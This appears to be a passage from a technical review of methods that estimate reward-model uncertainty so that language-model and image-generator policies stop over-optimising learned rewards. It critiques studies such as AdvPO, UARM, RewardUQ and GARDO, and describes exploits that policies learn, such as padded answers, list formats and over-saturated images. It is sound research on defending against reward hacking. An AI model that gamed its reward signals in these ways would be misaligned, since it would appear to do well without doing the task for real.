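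The diversity term had a clearer effect under optimisation. With plain adapters, uncertainty rose quickly until the policy's KL divergence reached about 50, after which it barely distinguished good outputs from over-optimised ones. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose gradually throughout. In the summarisation experiment, a 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data and judged the results. A policy trained on the mean score of the diverse adapters still exploited them. Subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from the mean stopped the decline in gold score across four random seeds. However, Zhai and colleagues did not train a policy with a penalty based on plain adapters, so the benefit may come from the penalty rather than the diversity term.

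In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) shared even more of the network. Their reward model had one body and three linear heads, each of which computed a score from the body's features, and the policy's reward was the lowest of the three scores. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 15 epochs and judged it with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Ordinary PPO showed the usual rise and fall in gold score. The three heads prevented most of the fall and, averaged over three seeds, did about as well as an ensemble of three separate reward models.

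Heads on shared features can disagree because they start from different random weights. If the features are fixed, plain gradient descent changes a head's weights only in directions in which the paired training responses differ, so each head keeps its starting weights in every other direction. The heads therefore disagree most about outputs that are unusual in ways the training comparisons didn't cover. But if the shared body gives an exploit the same features as a good answer, each head will give both the same score.

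### Distance in the last layer's features

Unfamiliarity can also be measured without any ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, start from the numbers in a reward model's last layer, which the model multiplies by a set of weights to get the score. For an output with last-layer features $e$, they define

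$$u = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over every response in the preference data, $I$ is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant and $b$ sets the scale. Suppose λ and $b$ are both 1. An output that lies one unit along a direction shared by 10,000 training responses has an uncertainty of 0.01. If no training response had any component in its direction, its uncertainty would be 1. The matrix needs inverting only once, so the estimate adds little work during training.

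Zhang and colleagues prove that $u$ plus a constant bounds the error of the score with high probability, assuming an infinitely wide network. A weakness of their formula that isn't apparent from the theorem is that $M$ sums over individual responses, while preference data only give a reward model information about differences between two responses. If all 20,000 responses in 10,000 pairs share some feature with a value of 1, the formula gives that direction an uncertainty of 0.007, although the comparisons contain no information about the feature's weight. Summing over the differences within pairs would give an uncertainty of 1. The Bayesian method that Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) test in *RewardUQ*, a comparison of uncertainty estimates, uses these differences.

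To test the estimate, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a reward model of the same size and recorded the policy's outputs every ten steps. A 13-billion-parameter gold model supplied the true reward. On both assistant replies and summaries of Reddit posts, $u$ rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise steadily as the gap widened. Using five of these models instead of three did not help.

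This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that measuring distance detects overrated outputs that ensemble disagreement misses, but it is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ensemble's failure to the small size of its members, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measuring distance. The gap and the unfamiliarity of the outputs also both tend to grow during training, so any measure that increased with the number of training steps would correlate with exploitation, even if it couldn't identify which outputs are overrated.

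Their training method, AdvPO, applies pessimism to the policy's average output instead of to each output. It assumes the worst last-layer weights within a plausible range and maximises the policy's advantage over a set of reference answers under those weights. If $g$ is the difference between the policy's average features and those of the reference answers, the worst case lowers the estimated advantage by

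$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

Unusual features in opposite directions cancel out in this average. If half of the answers are unusually formal and the other half equally casual, penalising each answer separately would lower the reward of all of them, but AdvPO would not penalise the mixture. Zhang and colleagues prove that this makes AdvPO less conservative. However, it protects only the average reward, so individual answers can still be badly overrated.

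They then trained policies on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the policies' answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first method named in each row won and lost. The rest were mostly ties.

| Comparison | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty on each output, against PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| Distance penalty on each output, against a three-model ensemble penalty | 39.5 to 31.0 | 64 to 26 |
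| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| AdvPO against adapter ensemble | 65.5 to 19.0 | 84 to 16 |

The reference answers account for much of AdvPO's success on summaries. Its lead over PPO was 57 percentage points, but only 16 when PPO had the same references. The first row is a cleaner test of the uncertainty estimate and shows a modest gain on assistant replies and a larger one on summaries. The adapter ensemble in the last row is Zhang and colleagues' implementation of Zhai and colleagues' method, and it also lacked the reference answers.

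### Penalising atypical answers in best-of-n

In reinforcement learning, agents that explore sometimes get a bonus for curiosity. A small network tries to predict some property of each situation, and a large prediction error indicates that the situation is new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned this bonus into a penalty for best-of-n sampling. Their method works as follows:

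1. Take a frozen reward model and record the features in one of its inner layers for a large set of ordinary answers from the generator.
2. Train a second, smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce those features from the question and answer.
3. When choosing among new answers, measure the squared error of the predictor on each one. Put errors and reward scores on the same scale and subtract a multiple of the error from the score.

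The predictor needs questions and sampled answers but no human judgements. Its prediction error should be low on answers like those it was trained on and high on atypical ones.

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter language model and checked them against known solutions. They trained the predictor only on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks from other fields. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of correct choices at the best number of answers per question, and the second is the percentage at 512.

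| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from drawing more answers, even on unfamiliar kinds of question. But as the last column shows, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model did better than combining the penalty with the reward on two of the tests, and almost as well on GSM8K. On these tests, then, the penalty largely replaced the reward model's score, rather than just correcting a useful score in a few doubtful cases. The best results on GSM8K came with a weight of 0.8 on the penalty and, evidently, 0.2 on the reward.

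Typicality may be a good guide here because each question has one right answer and the generator often produces it. It could be a poor guide to open-ended writing, where the most typical story is rarely the best. Repeatedly choosing typical answers may also reduce variety, which Yu and colleagues did not measure in their main experiments.

In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long answer to a question about laundry first out of 1,000, although it contained a mistake and ended without the required answer format. The penalty lowered it to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting the format, which is much easier than detecting bad reasoning.

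The choice of features mattered a great deal. At a weight of 0.8, accuracy at 512 draws was 81.0% when the predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's features and 74.9% when it learned to reproduce the output of a random network. Full-size predictors had about half the prediction error of lightweight ones but gave lower accuracy at 512 draws (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become accurate enough to reproduce even the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer signals that they are unusual.

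### Can distance reveal shared errors?

Afrin and Shihab's proof that an ensemble can't detect an error its members share applies to methods that use only the members' scores. It doesn't rule out using distance from the training data, because that is additional information. But instead of outside evidence, this method relies on the assumption that scores are less reliable for unfamiliar outputs.

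This assumption is reasonable when reward models all extend the same trend too far, as in the earlier example of five models that agreed almost perfectly on the value of length. A distance measure could heavily penalise a very long answer despite that agreement, provided that length affects the features it uses.

A measure of distance would probably miss the list-format exploit that Eisenstein and colleagues' whole ensemble scored too highly, because about 8% of the answers in their preference data were already lists. It would also miss a bias that human raters share, such as a taste for flattery, because the data would contain plenty of flattering answers. Distance can also penalise an excellent answer because nobody has written one like it before.

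A direct test would collect outputs to which a whole ensemble gives high scores with low uncertainty, have people judge them, and check whether the overrated ones lie further from the training data than the others. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues make this comparison in their main experiments. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell with each of several reward models when many answers were drawn, but they did not establish whether these models overrated the same answers.

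### Heads that predict a distribution

A reward model can also estimate the spread of its own scores. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter model a head that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. The model draws a score for each quality from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, then combines the scores into one reward. The standard deviations represent variation in human ratings. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues trained three such models and took the largest gap between their scores, which again requires the extra computation of an ensemble.

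They tried two ways of training the head. Maximum likelihood fits both the mean and the spread to the ratings. The alternative draws a random score and penalises its squared distance from the human rating $R$. Averaged over the draw, that penalty is

$$(\mu - R)^2 + s^2$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted mean and $s$ the predicted standard deviation. Reducing $s$ always lowers the penalty, however much raters disagree, so a fully trained head would report no uncertainty at all.

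This second method nevertheless gave the better reward model. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, it scored 92.9 with one starting model and 89.9 with another. An ordinary head scored 92.0 and 88.3, and the maximum-likelihood head scored 91.7 and 87.6. Learning the spread properly therefore did not improve accuracy. Lou and colleagues also report that training only on outputs with low uncertainty produced better language models. This filtering is useful for improving quality, but the result doesn't show whether the spread identifies exploits.

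Models that learn a spread from comparisons instead of ratings face a further difficulty, because a small gap between two answers' mean scores can predict the same preference as a larger gap with more noise. Yang and colleagues place *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) in this family. Random variation in the two scores brings the predicted preference closer to 50%. A mean gap of 2 with a noise variance of 8 predicts that people will prefer the better answer about 73% of the time, and so does a gap of 1 with no noise. More comparisons of the same two answers can't show which explanation is right. That would require comparisons with other answers, which don't exist for an exploit that is new to the reward model.

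### Calibrated intervals and smaller advantages

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method meant to correct both the reward score and the way GRPO uses it. Its opening example has four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. One gives good, concise advice and gets a reward of 8. Another ignores the request for brevity, is full of bold type and buzzwords, and gets 20. The group's average is 9, so GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good answer −0.15. Training then makes the good answer less likely.

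Their method, UARM, first trains the reward model to predict quantiles of an answer's rating instead of a single number. For the 90% quantile, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is therefore lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. The median serves as the reward, and the other quantiles divide the possible ratings into intervals that should be equally probable.

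The next step, conformal calibration, checks these predictions against ratings that the model has not seen:

1. For each rated answer in a calibration set, find the shortest stretch of one interval, then of two adjacent intervals, and so on, until the stretch contains the actual rating. Record how many intervals it took.
2. Sort these counts. For 90% coverage with 1,000 calibration answers, take the 901st smallest.
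3. For a new answer, use the shortest stretch with that many intervals as its prediction interval. A wide interval indicates an unreliable score.

UARM then converts the width of each answer's interval into a noise variance $n_i^2$. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, which leaves an estimate $s^2$ of how much the true rewards differ. If the result is negative, $s^2$ becomes a tiny positive number. The new advantage is

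$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward. The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very unreliable one.

This addresses a defect of GRPO, which magnifies tiny differences in reward even if they are only noise. With rewards of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04, a noise standard deviation of about 0.011 or more would reduce UARM's advantages almost to zero. When all scores are equally noisy, UARM multiplies GRPO's advantages by $s$ divided by the group's standard deviation, although Pan and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent in that case. The scaling is an improvement, because a group whose differences are mostly noise should have less influence.

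UARM does not fully repair its own example. The rewards have a variance of about 44. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. The padded answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, but the good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to about −0.22. The padded answer still raises the average to 9, so the good answer counts as worse than average. Under this formula, no amount of uncertainty can change the sign of an advantage. Giving uncertain rewards less weight in the average would lower it to about 5.4 and make the good answer's advantage positive. A pessimistic estimate that subtracts two standard deviations of noise from each reward would reverse the ranking, leaving 0 for the padded answer and 6 for the good one.

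If the padded answer's noise variance were 200 instead, the average noise would exceed the variance of the rewards, and all four advantages would fall almost to zero. One very uncertain answer can therefore stop the policy from learning much from the group. UARM makes this more likely by dividing the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645. For a normal distribution, that width is 3.29 standard deviations, so the formula overstates the noise variance by a factor of four.

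Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on three datasets of rated answers, one of which, UltraFeedback, uses ratings from a language model instead of people. For each method, they selected the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The table shows the share of variation in those answers' ratings that the reward model's predictions explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
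|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on every dataset, by a small margin over the best competitor. But each method chose its own half of the answers, so the methods were not predicting the same ratings. The main results also don't include how often the intervals contained the rating, which calibration is supposed to control.

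Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they did not train a policy, and they list tests of online training as future work. Their experiments support the claim that UARM predicts ratings better on ordinary data, but its effect on exploitation remains unknown.

### The coverage guarantee under optimisation

The proof that UARM's intervals contain 90% of ratings is simple. If a new answer comes from the same source as the 1,000 calibration answers, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. It is therefore among the lowest 901 at least 90% of the time. (The proof also needs each longer stretch to contain the shorter ones. This can fail when ratings have two peaks, as they might for an answer that people either love or hate.)

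Optimisation breaks the condition that makes the ranks equally likely. Suppose 1% of the calibration answers use a trick that makes the reward model score them too highly, and their intervals never contain the true rating. The intervals can still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 90.9% of the other answers. If training leads the policy to use the trick in half of its outputs, coverage drops to about 45%, although neither the reward model nor the intervals have changed.

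Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that coverage approaches 90% for individual answers and not just on average. The proof assumes that the predicted quantiles become accurate as data accumulate. The result would solve the problem if it held for every answer, but it allows exceptions whose total probability under the calibration distribution shrinks towards zero. A policy optimised for high rewards can make these exceptions common.

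Shrinking the advantages also limits how much overrated answers with wide intervals affect the policy, so the overrated answers it learns from are mainly those with narrow intervals. Training therefore selects for errors in the uncertainty estimate as well as in the score.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during training may make the intervals unreliable, and they propose recalibrating as training proceeds. This could work, but only if the new calibration data include ratings of the policy's latest outputs, which developers could also use to correct the reward model.

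### Does better calibration mean less exploitation?

The broadest comparison of these estimates is *RewardUQ*. Yang and colleagues tested four methods:

- **Small heads:** 20 small networks on the features of a frozen language model.
- **Adapters:** eight low-rank adapters.
- **Dropout:** 20 scores from one model, each with a different random part of its last features switched off.
- **Bayesian head:** one linear head, with uncertainty calculated from the differences between paired training responses.

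The reward models were trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. The language models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but adapters and dropout were used only on models of up to 4 billion because of the compute they require.

A method counted as confident about a pair of answers if the intervals for the two answers did not overlap. The ranking score rose with confident correct predictions and fell with confident mistakes. For example, a reward model that gets 80% of pairs right, with confident correct predictions on 50% of all pairs and confident mistakes on 5%, scores 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36, or about 0.46.

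The Bayesian head did best in most settings but worse than the small heads on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. Both did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. The intervals extended two standard deviations either side of the score for the small heads and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head, so this choice may explain part of the difference in confidence.

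Calibration differed less between the methods. In their summary, Yang and colleagues put the calibration error below 0.10 for every method, and the error of the upper and lower bounds below 0.04. The full results include one exception, where the error of the bounds rises sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. A low error for the bounds is also easy to achieve, because the measure only penalises bounds that are too tight, so intervals wide enough to allow any preference would have an error of zero.

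Yang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates in isolation, so their results can't show whether better calibration reduces exploitation. The studies that did optimise against reward models give little reason to expect that it does. Zhai and colleagues' diversity term did not affect calibration on the small model, although it changed how uncertainty grew during optimisation. Ahmed and colleagues describe the minimum of their three heads as technically miscalibrated, yet it protected the policy. Gleave and Irving's earlier ensemble was well calibrated on average, but disagreement among its members predicted its errors poorly.

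Calibration error can also miss a rare trick whose effect on people's preferences the reward model predicts badly. Suppose a trick appears in 1% of test pairs, and the reward model gives a 99% probability that people will prefer the answer that uses it, when only 1% of them do. This adds at most 0.0098 to the calibration error, far too little to stand out among errors of up to 0.10. Yet a policy that finds the trick could use it in every answer. Calibration on ordinary data mostly reflects how well a model predicts disagreement among raters on common kinds of answer, and a policy being optimised soon produces uncommon ones.

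Calibration is still useful, because a badly scaled estimate is hard to turn into a penalty, and intervals that fail on ordinary data are unlikely to work on unusual outputs. To test whether it also predicts reward-model exploitation, researchers could train policies against each of the *RewardUQ* reward models with the same uncertainty penalty, then compare the calibration errors with the later fall in true reward. They could also measure calibration on the policies' own outputs, where a trick that was rare in the test data would appear more often.

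## Tests of uncertainty estimates on image generators

Exploitation is often easier to notice in an image than in a long text answer. People can see a duplicated arm at once, but they have to check a false distance to an airport. However, image researchers rarely have one large gold model to stand in for people. They mostly judge a tuned generator with several held-out reward models that each measure something slightly different, and some of their uncertainty estimates come from comparing such models.

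### What image generators learn to exploit

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned Janus-Pro, a token-by-token image generator, against several rewards and examined how each affected the images. One was HPS, a preference model built on CLIP. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check for the requested objects. The third, ORM, was a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with the detector.

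Each run mainly improved the scores closest to its own reward. Training on the detector or ORM lowered measures of preference and beauty. Training on HPS raised those measures at first but lowered scores for whether images showed the right objects, and its results began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000.

Experiments with other rewards found further faults. *GDRO* (2026) took its reward from optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in a picture. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward and GenEval, the detector-based test of objects, numbers, colours and positions from the Flow-GRPO experiments. *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes training on HPSv3, a newer preference model. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a version of HPS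 with CLIP.

| Reward | What the generator learned to produce | Study |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, with or without the detector | Over-saturated colours, vivid and unrealistic backgrounds | Hong and colleagues |
| Object detector or ORM | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety | Hong and colleagues |
| OCR | Lettering that dominates the picture and crowds out detail | *GDRO* |
| OCR or GenEval | Noise and blurred backgrounds | He and colleagues |
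| HPSv3 | Stiff, front-facing faces and objects, invented detail | *DiT-Reward* |
| HPS and CLIP | Pixelated stylisation, exaggerated contrast | Sun and colleagues |

All four of Hong and colleagues' reward settings also produced structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with such an error and one without, and compared the scores each reward model gave them. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, an aesthetic predictor in 42%, and ImageReward, another preference model, in 68%. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Combining models that barely detect these errors can't do much to discourage them, and adding the detector to HPS solved only part of the problem.

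Hong and colleagues added a reward that targets the known fault. They used about 200 labelled pictures to refine the wording of a question about unintended artefacts, prompted a vision-language model with it, and rewarded the generator for a high probability of the answer "no". This reward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the pairs. The benefit was clearest on the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, with GPT-4o used to score the images. HPS training alone raised the aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. With the extra reward, realism reached 0.66 and the aesthetic score was 0.58. On the 1-billion-parameter version, which started out much less realistic, HPS training alone improved both scores. The method requires people to identify the error first, so it offers little protection against an exploit that nobody has noticed.

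### Early uses of uncertainty

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, estimated a reward model's confidence by changing the prompt. If the prompt asks for two dogs, their method also scores the picture against contrasting prompts, such as one for three dogs. The new reward is

$$r'(x_0, y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}$$

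where $y$ is the picture, $x_0$ the real prompt, each $x_j$ a contrasting prompt and τ a constant. Suppose τ is 1 and there are two contrasting prompts. A picture that scores 2 for its own prompt and 1 for each of the others gets 0.58. If it scores 2 for all three, the model evidently can't tell the prompts apart, and the picture gets 0.33.

This formula cancels out any increase in score that is the same under every prompt. That makes it a good defence against a reward model's general bias towards bright colours, for example, but it can also cancel out the increase from a real improvement in image quality.

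Kim and colleagues applied the formula to both ImageReward and PickScore and averaged the results, subtracting a variance penalty for some kinds of prompt. They tested the rewards on 27,500 pictures that human annotators had marked as matching or not matching their prompts. A matching picture outscored a non-matching one 76% of the time with PickScore, 78% with contrasting prompts and 82% with the ensemble added. With random prompts instead of contrasting ones, the figure fell to 64%.

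Kim and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, and asked people to compare the results. When they fine-tuned it on its own best-scoring pictures, images from the model tuned with their reward won about twice as many comparisons on match to the prompt as those from models tuned with ImageReward or PickScore alone, with similar image quality. Reinforcement learning improved the match more but lowered image quality. They suspect quality fell because their annotators had mainly judged the match. Another likely reason is that general quality cancels out of the formula.

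*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) applied pessimism more directly. It used a reward model trained on ratings of photographs and subtracted a penalty for pictures unlike the rated ones. Tuning without the penalty could take Stable Diffusion far from the kinds of picture it originally made, while tuning with it produced more attractive pictures within that range. The true reward was an automatic aesthetic score, set to zero if a vision-language model did not detect the requested object.

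An exploration bonus for images whose reward is uncertain can also work, if new ratings are available during training. In *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), Stable Diffusion reached an aesthetic score of 8.17 with the bonus and a fixed number of ratings, compared with 6.24 for a greedy version and 7.22 when the ratings were not chosen adaptively. An automatic predictor supplied these ratings, so they were cheaper and more consistent than human ratings.

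### How GARDO works

He and colleagues' method, GARDO, leaves the reward itself unchanged. It uses uncertainty to decide which pictures the KL penalty should apply to:

1. Generate 24 pictures for a prompt. Score each one with the reward used for training and with two auxiliary models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.
2. Convert each score into a rank, $w$, the share of pictures in the batch that it beats. Subtract the average of the two auxiliary ranks from the rank under the training reward:

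$$U(y) = w(r(y)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(r_{\text{aesthetic}}(y)) + w(r_{\text{ImageReward}}(y))\big]$$

3. Apply a KL penalty with β at 0.04 only to the pictures with the largest gaps, initially the top 10%.
4. Replace the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence exceeds 0.0001.
5. Multiply each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour among the 24.

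Suppose the reward is for legible text. A picture with perfect lettering on a noisy, blurred background might beat 95% of the batch on text, 10% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward. The gap between its text rank and the average of the other two is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, so the penalty applies. A picture that beats 95% on text and 90% on both other scores has a gap of 0.05 and is not penalised.

Using ranks makes the three models' scores comparable even though their scales differ. The gap is also signed, so GARDO singles out only pictures that the training reward ranks higher than the auxiliary models do. Ensemble variance has no sign, so using it as a penalty can penalise a good output that most members score too low.

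However, the gap only partly measures epistemic uncertainty. A text detector, an aesthetic predictor and a preference model would rank pictures differently even if each were perfectly accurate. A plain photograph of a correctly spelled shop sign may get a large gap because it is plain, and more training data would not close that gap. The gap is better described as a sign that a picture scores well on the trained quality and badly on others.

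Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, provide some support for using such warnings. They trained a generator on CLIP's score alone. After 400 steps, that score had risen by 7.3%, while two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. But a fourth score, ICT, rose by 6.2%, although it predicts people's choices far better than CLIP does (88% compared with 60%). An accurate auxiliary model can therefore still fail to detect the change. GARDO's own auxiliary models would probably miss many structural errors, since in Hong and colleagues' test the aesthetic predictor favoured the faulty picture more often than the clean one.

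GARDO also adjusts the penalised share during training. The share rises by a tenth when the batch's average gap is the highest in the last 20 epochs, and falls by a tenth when it is the lowest. As published, this rule can't detect that rewards are becoming less reliable. When no scores tie, every reward model gives the batch the same average rank, just under a half, so the average gap is always zero. Only ties can change it, and these are common with GenEval and OCR because many pictures get full marks, and more of them do as training succeeds. In practice, the share stayed close to 10%.

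The resets make the penalty weaker than its β suggests. If the penalty applied to every picture and the policy reached its optimum between resets, the odds formula implies that $n$ stages would have the same effect as one stage with β divided by $n$. A run of 2,000 steps has at least 20 stages, so a β of 0.04 would be equivalent to 0.002 or less. Real stages are probably too short for the policy to reach its optimum, but the penalty still only slows the policy's movement without limiting how far it eventually goes.

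### The diversity term

GARDO measures the distance between two pictures with DINOv3, a vision network that turns each picture into a list of features. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is zero for identical pictures. Good pictures that repeat one another therefore get little or no credit. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged so that being unusual doesn't help a bad picture.

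He and colleagues describe this step as amplifying the advantages of varied pictures, but the formula mostly shrinks them, and they mention no rescaling in their appendix. The untrained generator's reported diversity of 21.84 appears to be a percentage, which would mean that pictures for the same prompt are about 0.22 apart on average. A picture's nearest neighbour is closer than that average. Distances during training may be smaller still, because all 24 pictures start from the same noise.

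Suppose four pictures have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the two better ones have distances of 0.2 and 0.1. The diversity term reduces the positive advantages to 0.09 and 0.13. The negative advantages then total eight times as much in magnitude, so the policy learns mainly by moving away from bad pictures. If the software follows the formula, the diversity term changes the size and balance of the updates as well as favouring variety.

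### GARDO's results

The main test of GARDO tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The study's "unseen" metrics include PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. PickScore and HPSv3 are the most useful checks on quality, because GARDO used the other two to decide which pictures to penalise.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
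| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.1 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Training without a penalty lowered HPSv3 by 2.97 points. The selective penalty and the resets together prevented 63% of that loss, and adding the diversity term raised this to 86%. For PickScore, the figures were 38% and 88%. GARDO lost none of the GenEval score, though HPSv3 and PickScore remained slightly below the untrained generator's scores. Diversity rose above its original level.

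The ordinary penalty preserved quality better but left the GenEval score at 0.81. It might have caught up with longer training, since Liu and colleagues trained for longer with an ordinary penalty in the Flow-GRPO experiments and reached 0.95 on this task with almost no loss of measured quality. GARDO's advantage may therefore be mostly faster training.

The text-rendering test gave similar results after 600 steps. The OCR score was 0.93 without a penalty, 0.86 with an ordinary penalty and 0.92 with GARDO, and the HPSv3 scores were 8.11, 9.89 and 9.75 respectively. When He and colleagues continued GARDO to 1,400 steps, the OCR score rose to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell to 9.51 and diversity fell from 21.60 to 21.03. Because the resets let the policy keep changing, a much longer run would be a useful test.

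He and colleagues also tested whether a penalty stops a generator from learning something new. They trained the generator on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten or eleven, which it had produced correctly only 1% of the time before this training.

| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Ordinary KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
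| Ordinary KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No KL penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

A strong ordinary penalty clearly limited the generator's performance, while GARDO did not. GARDO did noticeably better than unpenalised training on ten objects, but only slightly better on eleven.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues combined GARDO with DiffusionNFT, a different training algorithm, and the images lost variety without losing measured quality. The GenEval score again reached 0.95, and HPSv3 rose to 12.17, from 9.70 for the untrained generator. But diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57, even with the diversity term. Without GARDO or a penalty, it fell to 11.78.

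### Which part of GARDO deserves the credit?

These experiments show that the whole method works better than unpenalised training, but they don't show that the uncertainty estimate is responsible. A penalty of 0.04 on a tenth of the pictures averages 0.004 over the batch, less than half of the ordinary penalty's 0.01, and the resets weaken it further. A mild penalty on every picture, or on a random tenth, might produce a similar balance between task score and quality. He and colleagues don't report either of these simple controls.

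It is also unclear why the diversity term improved HPSv3 and PickScore. Pictures that exploit the reward model may resemble one another, for instance because they share a blurred background, and rewarding distance between pictures would then discourage them. Alternatively, the term may have slowed the policy's drift just by making positive advantages smaller. Rescaling the distances to average 1 within each group would help separate these explanations.

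HPSv3 has faults of its own. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a prompt for a black-and-white image where HPSv3 scored a colour picture at 10.95 and a correct black-and-white one at 9.28. That difference is bigger than most of the differences between methods in He and colleagues' tests. Training on HPSv3 also tended to raise the win rate as judged by HPSv3 while lowering it as judged by Gemini, Google's multimodal model. GARDO did not train on HPSv3, so its training did not directly reward exploiting such faults, but a rise in HPSv3 is still weaker evidence of quality than human ratings would be.

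GenEval and OCR score images by fixed rules, so results with them may not carry over to learned preference models. He and colleagues also trained one larger generator, FLUX.1-dev, on HPSv2, a learned preference model. They report faster learning than with an ordinary penalty and better scores on unseen rewards. This test is the closest to reward-model exploitation as it occurs in language models, and it deserves more attention than it gets in the study.

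### Removing the standard deviation

One of GARDO's findings does not depend on an uncertainty estimate. GRPO magnifies small score differences, which *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls an "illusory advantage". *Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons. In GARDO, He and colleagues instead stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, CLIP scores are spaced 0.01 apart in one group of four pictures and 0.001 apart in another. Without the division, the best picture's advantage is 0.015 in the first group and 0.0015 in the second, so the second group, whose differences are more likely to be noise, has a tenth of the influence.

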